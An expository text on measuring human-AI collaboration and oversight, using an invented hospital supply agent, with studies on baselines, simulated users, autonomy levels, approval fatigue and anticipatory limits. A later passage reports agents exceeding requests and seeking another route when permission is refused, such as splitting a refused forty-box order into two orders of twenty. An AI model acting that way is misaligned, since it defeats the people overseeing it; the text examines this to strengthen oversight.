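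A study of 667 people who solved reasoning problems found that the ability to solve them alone was distinct from the ability to solve them with AI. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with AI, but not alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* reports from the same research that people who gained a lot on problems the AI could solve also tended to gain a lot on problems it could not, which counts against the explanation that they simply copied its answers.

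The choice of model mattered too. People's performance improved by 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 23 points with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but in the terms used here they are augmentation, because they are measured against the person working alone and don't show that the pairs outperformed the models.

The hospital could use this kind of analysis to find out whether a poor joint result requires a different agent or better training. The analysis also weakens the case for treating collaboration effectiveness purely as a property of the product, because two companies with identical software would get different scores if one had recruited more perceptive testers.

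### A trial that lost its baseline

In Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the baseline was the same developers without AI. The trial came from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and chance decided on which tasks they could use AI. The measure was:

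change in time = average time with AI ÷ average time without AI − 1

The result was +0.19, so a task that would have taken two hours without AI took about two hours and 23 minutes with it. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. If a hospital asked its clerks whether the agent made them faster, they could say yes even if it had slowed them down.

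Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing their results beyond experienced developers working on mature projects, and the tools they tested are now out of date. The trial also measured only augmentation, since the AI never did the tasks alone.

When METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools from August 2025, the point estimates showed a speedup instead of a slowdown. Ten developers from the original trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included no change. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part held some tasks back for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which probably made these problems worse.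 It believes AI had become more helpful than these estimates indicate, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

The ward would have the same problem. After two years with the agent, few clerks would want to count boxes for a week to provide a baseline, and those who agreed might not be typical.

The substitutes for a baseline are weaker. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. In a METR (2026) survey, 349 technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work. One reason for the gap could be that people use AI for jobs that were never worth doing by hand. If the ward's agent produced a glove forecast every hour, the clerk would save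 a lot of time compared with making each one by hand, but nobody needs forecasts that often.

METR is also considering returning to simpler experiments, in which each developer gets a fixed task with or without AI. A developer of supply agents could use the same design to compare two versions of a product, so nobody would have to work without the product.

### The case for a product measure

Some product characteristics depend on something outside the product, so the fact that the measure involves a person is not a sufficient reason to reject Kuwajima and Ishikawa's placement. Reliability applies under stated conditions, and interaction capability refers to specified users. Regulators compare the fuel consumption of cars although it varies with the driver, because every car goes through the same test cycle.

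A developer could treat collaboration in the same way, with a fixed set of cases, a sample of clerks from the intended hospitals and a fixed amount of training. If version B of the agent leads to a better joint result than version A under these conditions, the difference comes from the product, because the clerks' skill affects both versions equally, or nearly equally if clerks are assigned to versions at random.

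Suppose version A gives an average joint score of 83 and version B gives 86, while clerks' scores have a standard deviation of 6. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the developer needs this many clerks for each version:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 6² ÷ 3² ≈ 63

If every clerk tries both versions on different cases, in random order, the developer needs far fewer clerks. About 16 in total would be enough if the difference between a clerk's two scores has a standard deviation of 4. That is practical for a new release, but hardly for every weekly update.

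The comparison only shows which version is better in the test. The hospital has to measure quality in use to find out what the agent achieves on a real ward. *Measurement and Quantification of Quality Characteristics In Quality-in-Use* (Fukuzumi, 2026) proposes measures for the revised model, including an organization's productivity before and after it installs a system. This measure suits collaboration because it covers the whole arrangement, including shifts, interruptions and delivery times. But if a hospital installed better scanners in the same month as the agent, the ratio of before to after would combine the effects of both. The ratio also doesn't show what the agent would have done alone.

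Suitability, another of Fukuzumi's measures, could fill this gap. It is the share of specified quality-in-use requirements that a system meets, and the hospital could include a requirement that the clerk and agent together do at least as well as the agent alone.

### Simulated users

Developers of AI agents can hold the user constant more cheaply by simulating one. In *τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a purchase. The agent has to ask the right questions, follow the shop's rules and change the order. A program then compares the shop's database with the correct final state. *τ-bench* runs each task several times and reports both the average success rate and how often the agent succeeds on every attempt, because an agent with a good average can still fail individual customers.

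Its successor, *τ²-bench* (2025), by Barres, Dong and colleagues, comes closer to testing collaboration because the simulated user can also act, for instance by changing a phone setting that the agent cannot reach. Agents did markedly worse when they had to guide this user than when they controlled everything themselves. The test therefore measures something about the product that a benchmark of the agent working alone misses, and a developer can repeat it overnight.

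*Collaborative Gym* (2024), by Shao, Samuel and colleagues, tests agents with both simulated and real people. When agents completed tasks with real users, the users preferred the collaborative agent's work to a fully autonomous agent's in 86 per cent of comparisons for travel planning, 74 per cent for data analysis and 66 per cent for writing about related research. The baseline here is the agent alone, which most experiments omit. But a traveller knows her own wishes, so she contributes information that no agent could have, whereas the clerk often looks at the same scanner reading as the agent.

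One objection is that simulated users do not behave like people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, compared them with real participants from four countries on tasks from τ-bench. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model simulated the user. Tests with simulated users also underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

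Nine points is three times the difference between versions A and B in the example above. The bias could be even larger for a simulated supervisor. A simulated customer has one thing to do and answers every message. A simulated clerk would read each alert the moment it arrived, unless the developer built in lunch breaks, interruptions and the boredom that follows hundreds of correct orders. An evaluator needs to learn about exactly these things, and would have to measure them in real clerks before simulating them.

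Simulated users are still good for finding faults. If an agent confuses a simulated user, which never gets impatient or distracted, it will probably confuse the clerk as well. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, and a developer who wants to rely on a pass should first show that real and simulated clerks rank the same agents in the same order.

### When the agent does better alone

Given the synergy of −2, a hospital would be right to let the agent order without supervision if all mistakes were equally serious and the 100 cases were typical.

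Mistakes are rarely equally serious, though. If one of the three errors the clerk caught involved a drug, and the hospital considers it as bad as ten wrong orders for gloves, her corrections are worth 12 ordinary mistakes. Her five needless rejections count as five mistakes, so weighted synergy is +7. The test cases may also omit the event the hospital keeps a supervisor for, such as a new kind of scanner fault, and an agent that scores well on last year's records could fail badly when it occurs.

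The hospital could also divide the work differently, with the clerk reviewing only the orders where the shelf count disagrees with recent deliveries. If those orders include all three of the agent's mistakes that she caught and only one of the five right answers she rejected, the pair would score 85 + 3 − 1 = 87. Synergy would rise from −2 to +2 with the same clerk and agent.

The concept of synergy is therefore still useful when the agent alone outperforms the pair, because the lack of synergy suggests that the arrangement needs work. It is less suitable as a target for the product. As agents improve, they leave fewer mistakes for people to correct, so a quality model that rewarded synergy would give a better agent a lower score.

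### Would the ranking hold on another ward?

To test whether collaboration effectiveness belongs to the product or to the team, researchers could have clerks on several wards work with each of several agents, on the same cases and for long enough to get used to each agent. They would also test every clerk and every agent alone. They should use one set of cases to find out whether the clerk or the agent is stronger and a different set to measure synergy, so that luck does not inflate the baseline.

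Joint scores would differ between wards anyway, because some clerks are more experienced than others, so the relevant comparison is how the agents rank within each ward. In this invented example, the ranking is the same in the first two wards and different in the third.

| Ward | With agent A | With agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 83 | 86 |
| Maternity | 88 | 91 |
| Intensive care | 88 | 84 |

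If nearly all wards resembled the first two, a developer could publish agent B's three-point advantage, and a hospital could rely on it without running its own trial. Kuwajima and Ishikawa's placement would then be defensible. If many wards resembled the third, a single product score would lead some hospitals to buy the wrong agent.

Existing experiments do not answer this question. The review and bird experiments show that synergy can be positive on one task and negative on another, but they tested only one level of AI accuracy, so they cannot show whether a better AI would have kept its lead on both tasks. Riedl and Weidmann compared two models, but only on reasoning problems.

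Until someone runs such an experiment, a standards committee would do better to put the joint result under quality in use and have evaluators report augmentation and synergy beside it as comparisons. The product model could include a narrower measure, the difference in the joint result between two versions tested on the same cases with the same sample of users. A developer who publishes that difference should also describe the users, because a hospital with very different clerks would need to repeat the test.

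## Can a system take more initiative without weakening human control?

When an agent improves, a hospital has a reason to let it do more by itself. Shneiderman puts automation and human control on separate axes, so in his view the clerk need not lose any control. But her attention is limited, and every alert, question and explanation uses some of it. If more initiative gives her more to check, there will be a practical trade-off between automation and control, even though the two are conceptually separate.

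### When to act, ask or do nothing

In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed that mixed-initiative systems, in which either the user or the software can start an action, should act, ask or do nothing, depending on which has the highest expected value for the user. His example in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* is LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. LookOut estimated from the text of a message how likely the user was to want this, and used the estimate to choose among the three options.

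Horvitz gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. On the ward it is easier to count losses and choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Suppose an unwanted order costs 9 points, a missed order costs 1 because the clerk can still place it herself, and a question costs 0.5 because it interrupts her. If *p* is the probability that she would want the order, then:

expected loss from ordering = 9 × (1 − p)

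expected loss from asking = 0.5

expected loss from doing nothing = 1 × p

Ordering is better than asking when 9 × (1 − *p*) is less than 0.5, so the agent should order when *p* is above about 0.94. It should ask when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.94, and do nothing when *p* is lower. For a drug where an unwanted order loses 99 points, it should order without asking only when *p* is above 0.995.

These thresholds assume that the clerk reads every question and answers it correctly. If she approves a share *s* of the questions without reading them, some unwanted orders will go out anyway, and the expected loss from asking rises to 0.5 + s × 9 × (1 − p).

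| Questions she approves unread | Do nothing | Ask | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p below 0.50 | p from 0.50 to 0.94 | p above 0.94 |
| One in five | p below 0.82 | p from 0.82 to 0.93 | p above 0.93 |
| Half | p below 0.90 | Never | p above 0.90 |

Once the clerk approves more than four in nine questions without reading them, asking is never the best option. An agent that is 92 per cent sure would then order gloves without asking. One that is 70 per cent sure would do nothing, although an attentive clerk might have told it to go ahead. The same limit applies if the clerk ignores questions and the agent treats silence as a no.

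In its basic form, the rule evaluates each question separately, so it does not account for how an unnecessary question may make the clerk less attentive later. A designer could correct for this by requiring a greater expected benefit from each further question before the agent asks it.

A bigger problem is that the agent has to estimate *p*. On the nights when the scanner was broken, an agent that relied on it could have calculated a 99 per cent probability that the ward wanted gloves. It would have followed the rule correctly and still sent all four wrong orders.

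Horvitz also studied when people welcome help. He recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling service themselves. They took longer with longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut adjusted the delay before its offers to match. This was a small study of one office task, but it suggests that timing affects whether people welcome help. The clerk may welcome a question when she opens the order screen at eight and resent the same question during a phone call. However, the system cannot always wait for a convenient moment, because an order may have to leave at six.

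### How many agents one person can supervise

If the agent works well, the hospital may ask the clerk to supervise several wards. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it as:

fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) ÷ interaction effort

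Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is roughly the time a person needs to restore that performance. If the clerk can leave each agent alone for 55 minutes and then needs 5 minutes to correct it, her fan-out is (55 + 5) ÷ 5 = 12.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) compare a car with a factory robot. A driver can hardly look away from the road, so nobody can drive two cars at once. A factory robot may run for months after a day of setup, so one person can look after many of them.

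More autonomy does not always increase fan-out. A more sophisticated supply agent might run for 115 minutes at a time but then need 15 minutes of the clerk's time, because its plans are harder to follow. The clerk's fan-out would then fall to 130 ÷ 15, or about 8.7. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that can work independently for a long time but needs its instructions in formal logic. Writing them could take more time than the robot saves.

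The formula gives an upper limit, and a real supervisor will manage fewer. Twelve agents that each need five minutes an hour would take up the clerk's whole day. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators did significantly worse when busy more than 70 per cent of the time. That would limit her to eight agents, even if she had no other work.

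Cummings and Mitchell also add the time a vehicle waits because its operator is busy elsewhere or has not noticed the problem:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of six minutes, the clerk's fan-out drops from 12 to 55 ÷ 11 + 1 = 6. In a simulation where people supervised four unmanned aircraft, including waiting times reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent. The main cause was loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next). The reduction was still 36 per cent with a highly automated system that left the operator to handle exceptions.

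The ward's supply agent is a harder case than the simple robots in these models. A robot that runs into a rock stops and waits for help, but the agent keeps ordering when a scanner breaks. Its neglect time is also hard to measure because nobody sees its performance fall. Olsen and Wood found that neglect times measured without a user were longer than in actual use, partly because people intervened early when they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot. The hospital would therefore have to measure neglect times with its own clerks using the agent.

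Fan-out supports the view that initiative and control compete for attention, but it also suggests a way for designers to reduce the competition. If the agent showed the shelf count beside yesterday's delivery, the clerk might deal with a problem in one minute instead of five. If the wait stayed at six minutes, her fan-out would rise from 6 to nearly 9, and she would be more likely to find the fault.

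### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. The ward examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | User's role | What the user can do | On the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Direct all the work and call on the agent for help | The clerk plans the orders and the agent looks up product codes |
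| 2 | Collaborator | Share the planning and the work, and take over at any time | She handles drugs and the agent handles gloves |
| 3 | Consultant | Give preferences, pause the agent and request changes | The agent plans the week's orders and asks for her comments |
| 4 | Approver | Resolve problems the agent cannot, and approve consequential actions | The agent asks only about orders above a set value |
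| 5 | Observer | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch | The agent orders everything and she watches |

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A hospital could buy a much more capable agent and still make it consult the clerk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that companies build for their own use, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

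The scale is convenient, but it combines how often an agent involves the user with how much power the user has to intervene. The ward's agent asks the clerk nothing, which suggests level 5. But she can cancel a single order, whereas an observer at level 5 can only shut everything down. Shneiderman's separate axes describe the agent better.

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. An independent body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its tools and surroundings, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if either changed. To find that level, testers could first let the agent work alone, then gradually add help until it reached a chosen success rate.

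If the required success rate were 95 per cent, the ward's agent would pass without help and count as level 5, whether or not it had a cancel button. A less capable version of the same design would need help to pass and so get a lower level. The test therefore ties autonomy to capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to avoid.

They recognize that an approver may start to approve actions without reviewing them. If a user can allow a risky action with one careless click, an agent at level 4 may be about as dangerous as one at level 5.

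### What people do with approval prompts

Coding agents provide the best evidence on this, because many ask for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this does not prove that users are careless. In the invented month on the ward, a clerk who approved 99 per cent of orders could have been right every time. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them, which suggests that they pay more attention when the decision matters.

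Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

The testers caught only six commands that the automatic check had missed, so adding human approval to the check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

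Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it used the study to justify replacing most prompts with the automatic check, which became the default on several plans in August 2026. It also does not report how many safe commands the check blocked by mistake in the experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, but their stakes did not fall during a session, so low stakes alone do not explain why they got worse.

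Smaller studies had similar results. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not make the effect of the command clear. For example, a prompt to run a set-up script may look routine, but approving it authorizes everything in the script.

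Some designers want agents to learn from past approvals which questions they can skip. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may result from fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust. On the ward, such approvals would undermine Horvitz's rule. The agent would raise its estimate of *p* each time the tired clerk clicked "yes", and would eventually stop asking about orders that she had been approving without reading.

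Data from ordinary use are more encouraging. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic study, reports that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. Experienced users were also more willing to let it run without approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they stepped in more often when something seemed unusual.

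The agent takes more initiative and people intervene more, as Shneiderman would hope. But interrupting the agent does not necessarily correct it, and the figures do not show how many serious mistakes people missed. People who keep using a coding agent may also differ from those who give up early.

Designers can run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can affect, and let it act there without asking permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent. The same reduction on the ward would leave the clerk with 64 questions a month instead of 400, or about two a day.

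They can also make it easier to give limited permission. With the redesigned prompts in *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted permissions with a defined scope 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. The clerk could use such a prompt to allow "gloves, up to forty boxes a week" instead of having to approve either one order or all future orders.

### Limits set in advance

A permission of this kind still applies while the clerk is asleep. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory on this idea. It argues that a person overseeing an agent while it works faces a dilemma. If she reviews every action, the agent saves her little effort, but if she reviews only overall patterns, she may see the harm too late.

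Under anticipatory oversight, a person sets a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. This consists of rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions, which specify when the agent must call someone. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. For the ward's agent, the agenda might include:

- Order only from approved suppliers.
- Place at most one order for gloves in any two nights.
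- Accept a small surplus to avoid a shortage.
- Call the night nurse if a drug's stock falls to zero.

Baum and colleagues draw on Sheridan, who divides a supervisor's work into planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long. An effective supervisor of a highly automated system therefore does more of her work before and after the machine runs.

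They also argue that a limit set in advance can express broader reasons than a decision about one action. In their example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence. She cares about each reply, but also about her group's reputation and the confidentiality of unpublished work. A human secretary would pick up these concerns over time, but the research leader has to spell them out for the agent.

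In the invented month, the limit of one glove order in two nights would have blocked two of the four wrong orders, while the clerk blocked none. She would have gained some control without having to monitor orders at night, and the agent could still have handled all other orders alone. This is good evidence that initiative and control can increase together, at least for mistakes somebody has foreseen.

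Baum and colleagues hold the person who sets the agenda answerable for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she had a chance to take precautions. At the hospital, that person should be the manager, unless the clerk has the authority to change the limits.

### Correcting the unforeseen

Developers cannot write a rule for every event because, as Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) point out in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, they cannot fully anticipate real surroundings before a system is put to use. The limit that stops the hospital's system from ordering surplus gloves could also stop a necessary order during an outbreak. If the hospital relied only on limits set in advance, it could not correct an unexpected mistake as it happened.

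An agent may also follow every rule and still cause harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with actions that are each allowed but together produce a forbidden result. For example, if the agent is allowed to order forty boxes for any shelf, it could order forty for each of five shelves and fill the corridor.

Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than asked while staying within the allowed workspace. These agents are also designed to look for another route when a user refuses permission, so an agent refused permission to order forty boxes could place two orders of twenty.

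Baum and colleagues answer that anticipatory oversight should complement intervention, not replace it. The escalation conditions bring a person back while the agent is working, and each inspection improves the next agenda. This reply is reasonable but does not fully answer the objection, because people also have to write the escalation conditions in advance, and an inspection comes too late for gloves that have already left.

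Flehmig and colleagues suggest a monitor that detects inputs unlike those the system has learned from and gives an operator information about the system's internal workings, so that she can decide whether to intervene. Such a monitor can detect an event that nobody thought to list. It could easily miss the broken scanner, though, because zero is an ordinary reading for a shelf. To catch the fault, it would have to flag zero as unusual on the morning after a delivery. A monitor that sensitive might also raise many false alarms and take up the operator attention it was meant to save.

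Limits on consequences are more robust than limits based on particular causes. A cap of sixty surplus boxes works whether the surplus comes from a broken scanner, a faulty forecast or a mistake nobody has imagined. A delay before dispatch also helps with any kind of mistake, provided somebody looks at the order in that time. The hospital would still need a way to stop the agent and undo its orders, and a person to call when a limit blocks something important.

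Researchers can test limits that people set in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares people who approve each action, people who let an assistant judge when to ask, and people who first write their own rules. All supervise the same 18 actions over a simulated day. A hospital could use this design with its clerks and add an event that no rule covers, such as a supplier changing the number of gloves in a box. If clerks who wrote rules stopped watching and missed this event more often than the others, the rules would have weakened human control over unforeseen events.

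### A profile with minimum levels

An agent's specification has to allow for these trade-offs. It could combine all the qualities into one score or use a profile that sets a separate minimum for each. The invented numbers below compare two supply agents.

| Quality | Measure | Minimum | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Wrong orders stopped in time ÷ wrong orders | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
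| Explanation | Orders with facts the clerk can check before dispatch ÷ all orders | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Collaboration | Right decisions by clerk and agent together ÷ all decisions | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Initiative | Orders the agent handles without a question ÷ all orders | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Average | Sum ÷ 4 | None | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Agent A has the better average, although half its wrong orders get through. It never asks the clerk anything, which offsets its poor control in the average but may be one reason she misses so many wrong orders. Using the profile instead of the average, the hospital would reject Agent A and accept Agent B.

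The hospital could give control more weight. In this example, Agent B would win if control counted for more than about 28 per cent of the score. But a different agent with even worse control might still win by scoring higher on other attributes, and the hospital would have to adjust the weights again. Setting a minimum for control avoids this, because an agent that falls below it is rejected whatever its other scores.

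Minimums also have disadvantages. Somebody has to choose them, and a minimum of 0.90 for control would exclude an agent that scores 0.89, although the clerk might never notice the difference. As the rule of twenty showed, small trials cannot reliably distinguish such scores.

The profile also has to state the circumstances. If Agent B reached 0.92 with a clerk at her desk, the hospital needs separate rows for night orders and drug orders, or a single average will hide the failure again. The hospital may also want to set a maximum level of initiative as well as a minimum, as in Feng and colleagues' certificates. For example, it could let the agent order gloves at level 5 but require approval for drugs.

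For now, a buyer would struggle to fill in the rows. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index of 30 agents. Before signing a contract, a hospital could ask each company for the missing results and treat any row left empty as a failure to meet the minimum.
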